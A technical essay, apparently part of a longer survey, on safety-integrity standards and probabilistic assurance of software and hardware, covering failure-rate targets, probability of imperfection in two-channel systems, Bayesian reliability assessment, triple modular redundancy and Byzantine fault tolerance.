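The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, has four integrity levels, from A to D. Engineers set the level of a safety goal, such as "the car must not brake by itself", based on how severe the injuries could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily the driver could control it. Software receives a level and a list of recommended methods, much as in aviation.

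The target for random hardware failures is below 10^-8 per hour (10 FIT) for each safety goal at level D, and below 10^-7 per hour at levels B and C. Engineers use these targets in practice. For example, an architect of driver-assistance systems gave 10^-8 per hour as the target in an interview reported in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026).

The target for one car is ten times looser than aviation's limit for one aircraft, and there are many more cars. If a million cars each run for 400 hours a year and just meet the target, about four will violate a given safety goal every year. Most of these violations need not cause a crash, but they are not "extremely improbable" in the aviation sense. The difference is partly a social choice. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) remark that people seem to tolerate deaths from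 cars more readily than deaths from aviation or rail.

ISO 26262 also has two ratio metrics. A single-point fault directly violates the safety goal in a part that no safety mechanism covers. A residual fault does so in a part whose safety mechanism misses it. At level D, these two kinds of fault together may make up at most 1% of the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware. A latent fault goes undetected and does no harm until another fault occurs with it. Latent faults may make up at most 10% of the remaining failure rate.

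For a chip with a total rate of 1,000 FIT, the single-point metric allows 10 FIT of uncovered faults, which equals the entire hourly target. A less reliable chip can meet the ratio and still miss the hourly target. Hardware failures in Meta's training job on 32,000 GPUs came to about 9,400 FIT per GPU. If safety mechanisms caught 99% of these, 94 FIT would remain, more than nine times the target. For a more reliable chip, the ratio is the stricter requirement, so designers have to add safety mechanisms even when the hourly figure is already low enough.

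To calculate the ratios, engineers need to know which faults matter, and formal proof can help identify them. Engineers usually inject faults into a simulated circuit and watch the outputs, but a simulation covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Marchese and Grosse used a formal tool that considers all possible input sequences. For a small open-source processor with 12,260 possible faults, the tool proved in two minutes that 3,257 of them could never affect a safety-critical output, so engineers could count these as safe without simulating them. Unlike the Airbus proofs, this kind of proof changes the hardware figures. However, the analysis covered only wires stuck at 0 or 1, and real defects in chips are more varied.

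### IEC 61508 and the nuclear limit

ISO 26262 is an adaptation of IEC 61508, which has four safety integrity levels, each with a range for equipment that works continuously and another for equipment that acts on demand. Habli and colleagues reproduce them:

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |
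| 3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 |
| 2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 |
| 1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 |

The monitor in the running example acts on demand. If its processor is rated at 100 FIT and technicians test it once a year, λT/2 gives a pfd of 4.4 × 10^-4, which is in the range for level 3. With monthly tests, the pfd drops to 3.7 × 10^-5, in the range for level 4. But the standard's architectural constraints limit a channel without a backup to level 3 at best, whatever its calculated pfd. These constraints serve a similar purpose to aviation's rule on single failures.

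The calculation covers only the hardware, so the monitor's software contributes nothing to the 4.4 × 10^-4. The software must instead follow the development methods for the required level. This amounts to setting P(W) to zero in the inequality from the first section and dealing with faulty software separately.

Nuclear regulators are less willing to do this. Regulators in Britain and several other countries treat a failure probability of about 10^-4 per demand as the best anyone can normally claim for a single software-based protection system, however carefully its developers worked. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not accept numerical reliability goals as the only evidence that a digital safety system is good enough.

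Rushby gives about 10^-4 as the lowest failure probability that testers can feasibly measure, using random inputs that arise as often in the tests as they would in operation. Researchers have assessed a reactor protection system this way. The British limit of 10^-4 is therefore close to what evidence about the finished product could support, without relying on the quality of the development process.

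Such a limit sets a minimum for the total. If the protection system's hardware has a pfd of 10^-6, reducing that tenfold hardly changes the total, because the software still contributes 10^-4. A plant that needs a lower figure has to add a second protection system of a different kind. At Sizewell B in England, for example, a system built from magnetic logic, with no software, backs up the computerised one. How much the second system lowers the total depends on whether the two can fail together.

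### Do stricter processes produce fewer failures?

Leaving software out of the sum is reasonable only if development assurance makes software failures rare compared with hardware failures. Rushby points out that nothing in the standards shows this. Level B has eight more objectives than Level C, and the associated failure-rate limit falls from 10^-5 to 10^-7. Level A has one more objective than Level B, and the limit falls to 10^-9. Nobody has explained how these additional objectives could make software a hundred times more reliable at each step. The last step is the hardest to justify, because its one added objective concerns a kind of test not designed to measure reliability. Measuring reliability directly is impractical, because a test long enough to demonstrate 10^-9 would take more than 100,000 years.

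Other safety engineers share this doubt. Habli and colleagues quote Felix Redmill, who wrote that the methods for each level of IEC 61508 were "the result of value judgements", and that following them does not necessarily achieve the level. They also quote John McDermid, who concluded that the available evidence, though not decisive, did not support the assumption that stricter processes produce software with lower failure rates. Habli and colleagues add that a process gives confidence, which concerns epistemic uncertainty, whereas a failure rate such as 10^-9 concerns aleatory uncertainty. They recommend arguing explicitly how the particular tests and proofs relate to each safety function, instead of appealing generally to compliance.

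One reply is that aircraft do not depend on any piece of software being that reliable, because no single failure may cause a catastrophe. This is partly right, since a designer who takes the rule seriously will add a backup that works differently, and the software can then be less reliable than 10^-9 suggests. But two identical computers running the same program contain the same bugs, so duplication alone does not satisfy the rule. The FAA therefore counts failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and it lists errors in requirements and design among the common causes that applicants must consider. Relying on the rule thus means assessing how independent two channels are instead of how reliable one program is, and independence is also hard to quantify.

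The other reply is the software's service record. Moy and Ledinot report that, from the introduction of DO-178B in 1992 until they wrote in 2013, nobody attributed a fatality to software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. Habli and colleagues cite case studies of operational data that suggest failure rates below 10^-7 per hour for some software. Testing before release can demonstrate only about 10^-3 to 10^-4 per hour.

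The record still cannot demonstrate a rate of 10^-9 per hour for any one program. If Rushby's fleet completed its 10^7 hours without a catastrophe, the rule of three from the previous section would put the total rate of catastrophes below 3 × 10^-7 per hour at 95% confidence. Averaged over 100 failure conditions, this is 3 × 10^-9 for each, only three times the requirement. But the average is little guide to any particular condition, and the evidence is complete only when the fleet retires. Pooling the records of many aircraft types gives more hours, but assumes that a new design resembles the old ones. The record also reflects everything around the software, including backups, pilots and corrections after minor incidents. It is therefore good evidence that the whole practice works for conventional aircraft, but weak evidence of what any one objective contributes.

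Bloomfield and Rushby state that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, the step that checks whether a system meets its specification and safety requirements. Yet the industry relies mainly on code reviews, static analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. They trace all modern aircraft failures to the validation of requirements, which should establish whether the safety requirements deal with every hazard. If they are right, a proof that software meets its specification strengthens the part of the assurance argument that already works best.

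Their main example is MCAS, a function in the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down. It relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after this sensor gave false readings, and 346 people died. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a single-sensor fault. The rule on single failures already existed, but it protects an aircraft only if the analysts recognise which failures would be catastrophic. The software did what its requirements specified, so a proof that it met them would have succeeded.

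## How can a proof be turned into a probability?

Software standards mostly prescribe how to develop a program and do not assign it a failure probability. An argument that adds software risk to hardware risk needs such a probability, because the inequality in the first section contains P(W), the probability that the proof or the specification is wrong. Testing the finished product cannot establish a low enough probability. Since the 1990s, researchers, many of them at City University in London, have therefore tried to estimate the chance that a program contains no dangerous fault.

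### Why testing is not enough

Suppose engineers run a program for n hours without a failure and know nothing else about it. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the best prediction is that it has about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing.

A short calculation shows where the even chance comes from. Suppose the program responds to separate demands, and an assessor begins by treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n demands without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives the chance of surviving m more as

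(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this is just over one half.

To support a rate of 10^-9 per hour, a test would have to last about 10^9 hours, or 115,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need more than a century. Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993, as did Littlewood and Strigini.

Even a failure probability of 10^-3 per demand is hard to show by testing, because testers must reproduce the real environment, reliably judge every output, and assume that the future will resemble the past.

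### Perfection and correctness

A program is correct if it meets its written requirements. It is perfect, in the sense introduced by Bev Littlewood of City University, if it will never suffer a critical failure however long it runs. A program can have either property without the other. MCAS did what its requirements specified but was not perfect. A monitor that misspells a word in its log is incorrect but may still be perfect, because the mistake endangers nobody.

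The probability of imperfection (pnp, for "probability not perfect") is the chance that a program contains at least one fault that could cause a critical failure. This needs interpretation, since any given program either has such a fault or doesn't. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, suggest imagining all the programs that developers might have produced for the same problem with the same methods. The pnp is then the chance that one drawn at random is imperfect. An assessor who assigns a pnp to a real program is expressing a degree of belief.

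The pnp limits the probability of failure on demand (pfd). Rushby splits the pfd into two cases:

P(fails) = P(fails | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect)

The first product is zero, because a perfect program does not fail. In the second, nobody knows how often an imperfect program would fail, but the probability cannot exceed 1. Therefore

pfd ≤ pnp

This is usually very pessimistic, since an imperfect program might fail on only one demand in a million. But the pnp also limits the chance that the program ever fails, however long it is used. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, give the example of a system that will face 10,000 demands. To be 90% sure that it never fails, an assessor could show that its pfd is at most 10^-5, or that it has a 90% chance of being free of faults. The second claim still holds if some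 demands become more frequent, as long as no new kinds appear.

They do not expect regulators to accept such a claim by itself. A 90% chance that an aircraft's software has no catastrophic fault might satisfy the rule that nobody should anticipate a catastrophe. But if such a fault would cause a crash on 1% of flights, few people would accept a 10% chance that the software has one. An assessor therefore also needs evidence that the software would seldom fail even if it were imperfect.

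### Multiplying a failure by an imperfection

The pnp is most useful when a second channel backs up the first. Littlewood became interested in such systems in the early 1990s, while helping to assess the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant. Its main computerised system needed a pfd no worse than 10^-3 and had about 100,000 lines of code, far too many for anyone to claim it was perfect. The backup was so simple that its designers might plausibly have claimed its design had no faults.

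Call the complex channel A and the simple one B, and suppose that either can make the plant safe. If A works on a particular demand, the plant is safe. If B is perfect, the plant is also safe. The system can therefore fail only when A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then make a very pessimistic assumption, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

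The next step is the important one. B was already perfect or imperfect before the demand arrived. Learning that B is imperfect therefore says nothing about whether this demand, drawn at random, is one that A will mishandle. If an assessor knows A's pfd and B's pnp, the two events are independent, and

P(system fails) ≤ pfd of A × pnp of B

The same argument does not work for two pfds, because a demand that is difficult for one channel tends to be difficult for the other.

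Littlewood and Rushby extend the analysis to monitors like the one in the running example. If the controller drives the equipment past a limit once in 1,000 hours and the monitor's pnp is 10^-2, multiplying the two gives 10^-5 per hour. This is an average over monitors that might have been built. The actual monitor is either perfect and never misses a dangerous reading, or imperfect and might miss one every 1,000 hours.

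Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for unnecessary shutdowns. Real emergencies are rare, which keeps the rate of missed shutdowns low, but a faulty monitor can raise a false alarm at any moment.

They leave out random hardware failures, arguing that these are better understood, small compared with design faults, and easy to add. That is reasonable when the pnp is 10^-2. But the monitor's processor, at 100 FIT with yearly tests, has a pfd of 4.4 × 10^-4, over four times as large as a pnp of 10^-4. A processor can also break down during operation, perhaps from the same heat or power surge that upsets the controller. The argument that B's condition preceded the demand does not establish that such a breakdown is independent of A's failure.

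### Doubts about both channels at once

The theorem applies to an assessor who knows both numbers. Real assessors have only beliefs about them, and these beliefs can be correlated. If A fails in a test, the assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would be a reason to doubt B as well.

This matters because the average of a product can be much larger than the product of the averages. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that one misunderstanding has made both channels useless, and that otherwise both are almost flawless. Each channel then has an average failure probability of about 1%. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10,000, but the assessor's beliefs imply a system failure probability of about 1 in 100.

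Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C for the worst case, in which a shared cause makes A certain to fail and B certain to be imperfect:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are the assessor's average values for A's pfd and B's pnp if there is no such cause. The formula is valid only if C accounts for all the dependence between the two beliefs. Littlewood and Rushby argue that it can. They say A's failures on difficult demands are no reason to doubt a machine-checked proof about B, because the proof covers every demand equally. On this view, dependence can come only from shared mechanisms and shared requirements.

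Five years later, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) were less strict in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*. They observed that a failure of A may suggest that the whole problem is difficult, which can reasonably lower an assessor's confidence in B. An assessor who agrees has to choose a larger C or use a method that does not assume independence.

With C at 10^-5, P_A at 10^-3 and P_B at 10^-2, the formula gives about 2 × 10^-5. If better verification reduced P_B a hundredfold, the result would only halve, because C would remain. Littlewood and Rushby think 10^-7 might be defensible for genuine common causes. They choose 10^-5 partly to allow for the dependence between beliefs and partly because British nuclear guidance recommends it as the limit for claims about common-cause faults.

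An incident in February 2005 illustrates what C has to cover. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier. The chosen computer gave correct commands but could not transmit them. An independent device measured the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to the same mistaken idea about how to judge a computer's health, which was in the requirements for both the fuel computers and the warning system. Proving that each component met its requirements would not have revealed this mistake.

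Littlewood and Povyakalo later found a method that needs no assumption about dependence, in which assessors "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 10^-4 and 90% confident that B's pnp is below 10^-4, the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10^-8. In the other 15%, the pfd could be anything up to 1, so the result can't go directly into a sum of probabilities such as the inequality in the first section.

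### Settling for almost perfect

Long failure-free service is weaker evidence that a program is perfect than it seems, because a program with a tiny pfd would have the same record. Zhao and colleagues report that, under the most pessimistic starting beliefs, even infinitely many successful tests do not raise confidence in perfection.

They therefore define a channel as quasi-perfect if its pfd is below some very small number ε. If p_B is the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, then

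P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − p_B) + pfd of A × p_B

The first term is not multiplied by A's pfd, because B's rare failures might occur on exactly the demands that defeat A.

The result depends heavily on ε. Zhao and colleagues consider a reactor protection channel that faces about two demands a year for 50 years. With ε at 10^-4, the channel has a 99% chance of handling all 100 demands without failure, so it would usually look perfect. But if A's pfd is 10^-3 and p_B is 10^-2, the formula gives 1.1 × 10^-4, eleven times the figure for strict perfection. To gain much from the second channel, an assessor needs evidence for an ε well below 10^-5, which tests alone can't provide.

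### What could be wrong with a finished proof?

To estimate the pnp of verified software, Rushby lists the ways a proof can be misleading. He excludes wrong requirements from the pnp, although they are the main cause of failure in safety-critical systems, because a simple monitor's requirements come directly from the safety case, and an error in the safety case discredits the whole system. In the two-channel formula, such errors belong in C.

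He then considers a system in which A has a pfd of 10^-4 and B needs a similar pnp, and suggests how to divide B's allowance:

| What could be wrong | Probability | How engineers can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statements do not mean what people intended | 10^-4 | Prove things that ought to follow from them; run the specification as a program |
| The analysis has gaps | 10^-4 | Extend the proofs; test on the real machine |
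| The proof tool accepted a false theorem | 10^-5 | Use a tiny or verified checker, or several different ones |

These figures add up to 2.1 × 10^-4, about twice the allowance, so they are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. They are also judgements rather than measurements, since Rushby bases the ranking on personal experience and says he cannot state what each hazard really contributes.

The ranking has some support. Researchers who used software tools to analyse specifications written by hand in the formal language Z found flaws in most of them. Engineers can completely rule out one kind of flaw, inconsistent assumptions, by constructing something that satisfies all the assumptions. Trying to do this would have exposed the contradiction in CakeML's theorem. Not every flaw is harmful. Other people found mistakes in several of Rushby's specifications, but none invalidated a theorem he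 had claimed.

The evidence for proof tools is more reassuring. All the major tools have had bugs, but Rushby knew of no false theorem that had reached wider use. Some tools check every proof step with a very small kernel, so only the kernel has to be correct. HOL Light, one such tool, has a kernel of about 400 lines, which researchers proved sound using a stronger version of HOL Light. They needed the stronger version because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sound prover cannot prove its own soundness.

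The allowance for gaps includes doubt about the processor. Rushby notes that most projects have no proof about the machine that runs their software and rely on many other people using it without trouble. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found discrepancies between their processor model and real implementations. Many were harmless, but they suggest that such gaps are common. If the argument gives design bugs in the chip their own term, as part of P(A), the assessor should leave them out of this allowance to avoid counting them twice.

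### Adding a clean record to a proof

An assessor who already has good reason to think that a program is perfect can learn more from a test than one who knows nothing about the program. Bayesian inference combines that earlier evidence with the test results. The assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible value of the program's probability of failure on demand (pfd), and then lowers the probability of values that would have made the observed successes unlikely.

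The difficulty is choosing the prior, because few assessors can justify a complete distribution and a convenient choice can be misleading. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of assuming that an imperfect program is equally likely to have any pfd between 0 and 1. Such a program would usually fail within a few tests, so a short run of successes produces a lot of unjustified confidence. The assumption seems cautious only because it makes the expected pfd of an imperfect program 0.5.

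Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as a probability P that the program is perfect. The mathematics then finds the most pessimistic prediction that any prior with this P could give. Strigini and Povyakalo show that in the worst case all the remaining probability, 1 − P, sits on a single pfd, q. If q were close to 1, the tests would already have revealed it. If q were close to 0, it would do little harm. The worst value lies in between, small enough to have escaped the tests but large enough to cause a failure later. After n successful demands, the chance of surviving m more is then

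[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

with q chosen to make the result as small as possible. For large n, this gives the following values, with the simple calculation from the start of this section in the first row for comparison:

| Belief in perfection before the tests | Chance of surviving n more demands | Chance of surviving 10n more demands |
|---|---|---|
| None; every pfd equally likely | 50% | 9% |
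| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% |
| 95% | 99% | 96% |

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the benefit as a tenfold multiplier. With 95% confidence that a system has no faults, n hours without a failure make another 10n likely. The last row is consistent with this, but the tests add only about one percentage point to the chance of survival, because a 95% belief in perfection already guarantees at least a 95% chance of surviving any period. The tests make much more difference over shorter periods or when the initial belief is weaker.

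Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, found a general solution that also covers tests with failures. They compared it with the assumption that every pfd is equally likely, under which an assessor needs 4,602 successful demands to have 99% confidence in the next 46. They then kept only the probability that this assumption gives to each of three pfd ranges, and took the worst case within each range. The requirement rose to between 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on the range boundaries. So the shorter test seemed sufficient mostly because of details of the prior that an assessor might not be able to defend.

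If the assessor has stated only a probability of perfection, one failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this result because engineers normally withdraw a supposedly flawless product when it fails and look for the cause. An assessor who has stated beliefs about three ranges can regain confidence after a failure, but in the example above one failure raises the requirement to between 52,000 and 63,000 demands. For some boundaries between the ranges, no number of later successes is enough, because a pessimist can always suppose that the true pfd lies just above the boundary. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the prior still strongly influences the answer for extremely strict targets.

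### Starting with a small fleet

A new product can enter service before there is enough evidence to cover its whole service life. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this strategy, which is known as bootstrapping. Suppose a fleet will eventually run for 10^9 hours, but only 10^5 of them in the first year. With strong prior confidence and the tenfold multiplier, 10^4 hours of testing can support the first year, and ten copies could complete that testing in six weeks. If the first year passes without a failure, its record supports more hours of operation in the second year, and so on.

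Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulating experience. He accepts it when developers begin with justified confidence in the design, but points out that early users still face more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this but reply that it is ethically acceptable as long as the risk is tolerable from the start and experience then reduces it.

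With 95% prior confidence, the table gives up to a 4% chance of a failure in the first year. That may be tolerable if the failure delays a train, but if it kills everybody on an aircraft, it is hard to see why the first passengers should accept the risk. In that case, the reply works only if the developers have other evidence that even faulty software would very rarely fail, or can justify a much higher prior.

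Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how quickly a fleet may grow. With 92% prior confidence in perfection, an operator can be 95% confident of no accident over a future distance five times what the fleet has already travelled. If the fleet stays the same size, a year of safe service supports five more years. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the fleet drives further each year, so a year of safe service supports only about 17 more months. A sudden increase in production shortens the period further.

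These calculations assume that neither the product nor its surroundings change. Bishop and colleagues think this is realistic for a driverless truck in a mine, but not for self-driving cars whose makers update the software frequently. After an update, the old record counts only if the makers can show that the new version is at least as safe. Hardware can change without an update. Some of the GPU defects described in the previous sections appeared only after about a year in service, so a first year without failures is weak evidence that the same chips will be reliable in their third.

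### Can anyone support a pnp of 10^-4?

The most direct way to support a claim about pnp is to count perfect programs from the same development process. By the rule of three, showing a pnp below 10^-4 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 programs, all of them perfect. No organisation has written that many verified safety monitors. Ten perfect programs would show only that the pnp is below about 26%. Both figures assume that somebody can recognise a perfect program, but years of service without failure show only that a program's pfd is probably very low. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* develops a way to use the records of several earlier, similar systems that have run for a long time without failing, though these records cover far fewer than 30,000 systems.

 

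Without a count, assessors must rely on judgement. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that experts estimate probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and seldom learns whether any was perfect. Littlewood and Rushby are more hopeful, because aircraft software has a good record and they see its development process as producing evidence of perfection. But they admit that nobody has experience of assessing a pnp. They consider values from 10^-2 to 10^-4 credible and deliberately use 10^-2 in their example.

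The history of formal specifications is another reason for caution. If most specifications contain a flaw before anyone analyses them with tools, and most of those flaws matter, later checks must miss only about one in 10,000 to reduce the probability of a remaining flaw that matters to 10^-4. Checks on a very small monitor might be that effective, but nobody has measured it.

The imagined population of programs also can't supply usable numbers today, because nobody can observe it and its boundaries are a matter of choice. Zhao and colleagues require its members to address the same problem, with teams of similar competence and the same methods. Including all formally verified software gives some data, but about programs that may be irrelevant, while including only monitors like this one gives almost no data. Inexpensive AI-written proofs might change this by letting a developer repeat the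 same process thousands of times and search the results for faults, although any misunderstanding of the requirements would affect every repetition.

This criticism weakens the claim that a particular pnp value is right, but the two-channel theorem still holds. The theorem assumes that the demand is drawn at random and that channel B was either perfect or imperfect beforehand, and both assumptions remain true if the pnp is only a degree of belief.

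An assessor can include that doubt in the calculation. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a claim that a system's pfd is 10^-9. If the assessor is 99% confident in the claim and believes that the pfd is at most 10^-3 otherwise, the bound is

0.99 × 10^-9 + 0.01 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-5

The 1% doubt is 10,000 times as large as the original claim. An assessor who is 99% sure that a pnp is 10^-4, but thinks it could otherwise be as high as 10^-1, should likewise use about 1.1 × 10^-3. Strigini (2025) recommends looking for weaker backup claims that would still hold if the main one proved false. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to record how often accepted safety claims turned out to be wrong, and by how much.

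For a monitor behind a controller with a pfd of 10^-3, a pnp of 10^-2 already brings the product down to 10^-5, the same size as C, so arguing for a pnp of 10^-4 would gain little. A system that depends on one verified program has no second factor to multiply by, so the bound on its pfd is the pnp itself unless its owners can also show that an imperfect version would seldom fail.

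## What can be proved when the proof itself allows for hardware faults?

The inequality in the first section counts every hardware fault as harmful because the proof assumes a processor that never fails. A proof with a weaker assumption might allow any one bit in the processor to flip and still establish that the monitor cuts the power when it should. A single flipped bit then no longer violates the hardware assumption, so P(A) has to cover only worse faults.

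### Writing faults into a theorem

A fault model lists the hardware faults that a proof allows for, with their number and timing. "At most one stored bit flips in any ten clock cycles" is a fault model. It excludes a worn-through wire, because it can cause errors in every cycle.

Researchers put the fault model into the rules that define how the machine runs. A normal rule might state that adding 2 and 3 leaves 5 in a register. An extra rule lets any register change to any value at any moment, up to a fixed number of times per run. A proof about all possible runs then covers every place and moment at which the fault could occur.

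Burlyaev and Fradet (2015), in *Formal Verification of Automatic Circuit Transformations for Fault-Tolerance*, did this for methods that add protection to a circuit automatically. If T is such a method, the theorem has this form:

for every circuit C, input i and output o, if C without faults turns i into o, then T(C) turns i into o despite any faults that the model permits

The proof, written in the Coq proof assistant, covers brief glitches in the logic and assumes at most one glitch in any k clock cycles. The protected circuit therefore has k cycles to clear one error before the next can arrive.

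Glitches need separate treatment from flipped bits. *Not All Faults Are Equal* (2026) describes how a glitch can spread through the logic. If two storage elements capture it, two bits are wrong at once, and a proof that allows for only one flipped bit doesn't apply.

### Three copies and a vote

The best-known protection is triple modular redundancy, in which three copies of a circuit vote, as the cores of the Trikarenos chip do. For each output bit, the voter computes:

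majority(a, b, c) = (a and b) or (a and c) or (b and c)

The theorem is that if at most one copy is wrong and the voter works, the output is correct. Its proof needs only three cases, one for each copy that might be wrong, because the other two agree in each case. For the monitor in the running example, the theorem would be that every reading beyond the limit leads to a shutdown command if all three processors receive the reading, at most one is faulty, and the voter works.

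If each of three copies is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is about 3 × 10^-6 when p is 10^-3.

The vote fails if a second fault hits another copy before the first fault is repaired. A flipped bit in a register can corrupt everything that copy calculates afterwards, so designers use voters to feed the majority value back into the registers. Each voter takes up space, and Fradet and Girault describe a method that uses proof to find voters a circuit doesn't need.

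If nothing is ever repaired, three voting copies last on average only five sixths as long as a single copy, because the first failure comes three times as soon with three copies and the second is fatal. With quick repair, coincidences between independent particles hardly matter. The memory of the small chip discussed earlier suffers about 3.6 × 10^-7 upsets per hour. At 100 million cycles per second, a second upset would follow within ten cycles of the first about 4 × 10^-24 times per hour. The assumption of one fault at a time is far more likely to fail because one particle upsets several circuits, or because a defect keeps producing errors.

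### Who repairs the voter?

The voter is a weak point because it has no backup. Suppose that each of the monitor's three processors fails silently at a rate of 100 FIT and that technicians test everything once a year. The chance that two of the three are broken averages (λT)², or 7.7 × 10^-7, compared with 4.4 × 10^-4 for one processor. A voter rated at only 1 FIT would add 4.4 × 10^-6, nearly six times as much as the three processors together. The calculation assumes that the processors fail independently, which is often untrue.

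*Who Checks the Checker?* (Rogenmoser, Sauter and colleagues, 2026) measured this weakness in simulations of a small RISC-V chip with three cores and error-correcting memory. When the researchers injected faults at the outputs of the voters, 16.33% caused a failure. They then made the protected regions overlap. Each core adds an error-correcting code to its outputs before the vote, so if a fault corrupts the voter's output, the next component detects the invalid code and corrects the error. The failure rate fell to 0.26%, and the remaining failures were all on one status signal that went straight to a pin of the chip.

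When every active part of the chip was protected, 100,000 random flips of stored bits caused no failures. By the rule of three, at most about 3 in 100,000 such flips would cause a failure, at 95% confidence. Glitches in the logic still caused failures in 0.12% of cases, mainly where three signals had to be merged into one at an output pin. Some vote or connection must always come last, so engineers have to make that part very simple or build the redundancy into the equipment it controls. Rogenmoser and colleagues warn that their simulations did not fully include the circuits that distribute the clock signal, where they expect faults to be serious.

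AP, Babu and John (2025), in *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection*, used Rocq (formerly Coq) to build a verified voter that chooses among redundant sensors on an aircraft. Their proof has similar limits, since it assumes that the number of new sensor faults in each cycle does not exceed a set maximum and that the hardware that delivers readings to the voter never fails.

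They also proved a limit on what any such voter can detect. Suppose a working sensor can be wrong by up to δ. If one sensor reads x + 3δ and the others read x + δ, the true value might be x, which makes the first sensor faulty, or x + 2δ, which makes all of them acceptable. Comparing the readings can't distinguish these cases, so an error of 3δ can go undetected. If δ is 2 degrees, a monitor relying on such a voter needs a safety margin of at least 6 degrees below the dangerous temperature.

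### Byzantine faults

Voting on outputs works only if the three copies start from the same inputs at about the same time. A faulty part can prevent this by sending different values to different recipients, which is known as a Byzantine fault. *Formal Verification of Algorithms for Critical Systems* (Rushby and von Henke, 1993) gives an example with three clocks. Clocks A and C are good and read 2:00 and 2:01. Clock B is faulty and shows 1:58 to A but 2:03 to C. If each good clock moves to the average of the three times it sees, A moves back by 20 seconds and C moves forward by 20 seconds, so they are now 100 seconds apart instead of 60. A broken clock that gives out random values can cause this.

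The algorithm that they verified has each clock ignore any difference larger than a cutoff Δ and average the rest. Suppose m of n clocks are faulty, good clocks start at most δ apart, and a clock can read another with an error of up to ε. Two good clocks can disagree about a third good clock by at most 2ε, and about a faulty one by at most δ + 2Δ. Leaving out drift between adjustments, averaging keeps the good clocks within δ of each other if

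δ ≥ 2ε + 2mΔ / (n − m)

The cutoff Δ has to be larger than δ, or a clock might ignore a good neighbour. The inequality can then hold only if 2m is less than n − m, so n must exceed 3m. The algorithm therefore needs at least four clocks to tolerate one Byzantine clock.

The same bound applies when several computers must agree on a sensor reading. Suppose a source sends 90 to one computer and 95 to another, and the two compare what they received. Each has two conflicting reports and can't tell whether the source or the other computer is faulty. *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025) recounts how researchers found that agreement, clock synchronisation and several related problems all need at least 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f Byzantine faults, then used one method to prove this for five problems.

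*SoK* (2025) explains why 3f + 1 participants are enough for one widely used protocol, which acts only when 2f + 1 participants support a decision. Among 3f + 1 participants, any two groups of that size share at least f + 1 members. At most f of these are faulty, so at least one correct participant belongs to both groups and prevents them from reaching contradictory decisions.

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong. Rushby and von Henke checked a careful published proof of the clock algorithm by machine and found that four of its five lemmas were false or flawed and that the main induction was incorrect. The algorithm still works, but the repairs changed the conditions it requires. *A Formally Verified Algorithm* (1993) reports a flaw in an agreement algorithm and verifies a corrected version. An informal proof of fault tolerance should therefore account for a noticeable share of P(W).

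Hardware engineers can also use the conditions of a checked proof as design requirements. In the clock proof, ε is the largest error allowed when one channel reads another's clock. For an assurance case, engineers can test whether real equipment stays within that limit, which is easier than testing a general claim that the hardware is correct.

### Protection inside a program

Software can also detect some faults on ordinary processors. Perry and Walker's *Reasoning about Control Flow in the Presence of Transient Faults* covers faults that make a program jump to the wrong place. Before each jump, the program stores a second copy of the destination in a reserved register. The code at the destination compares this copy with its own address and calls a recovery routine if they differ.

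The proof uses types, which are labels a compiler uses to check that a program handles its data consistently. Each value has a colour, and the type rules stop values of one colour from influencing values of another. The real destination is green and its copy is blue, so one flipped bit can damage only one of them.

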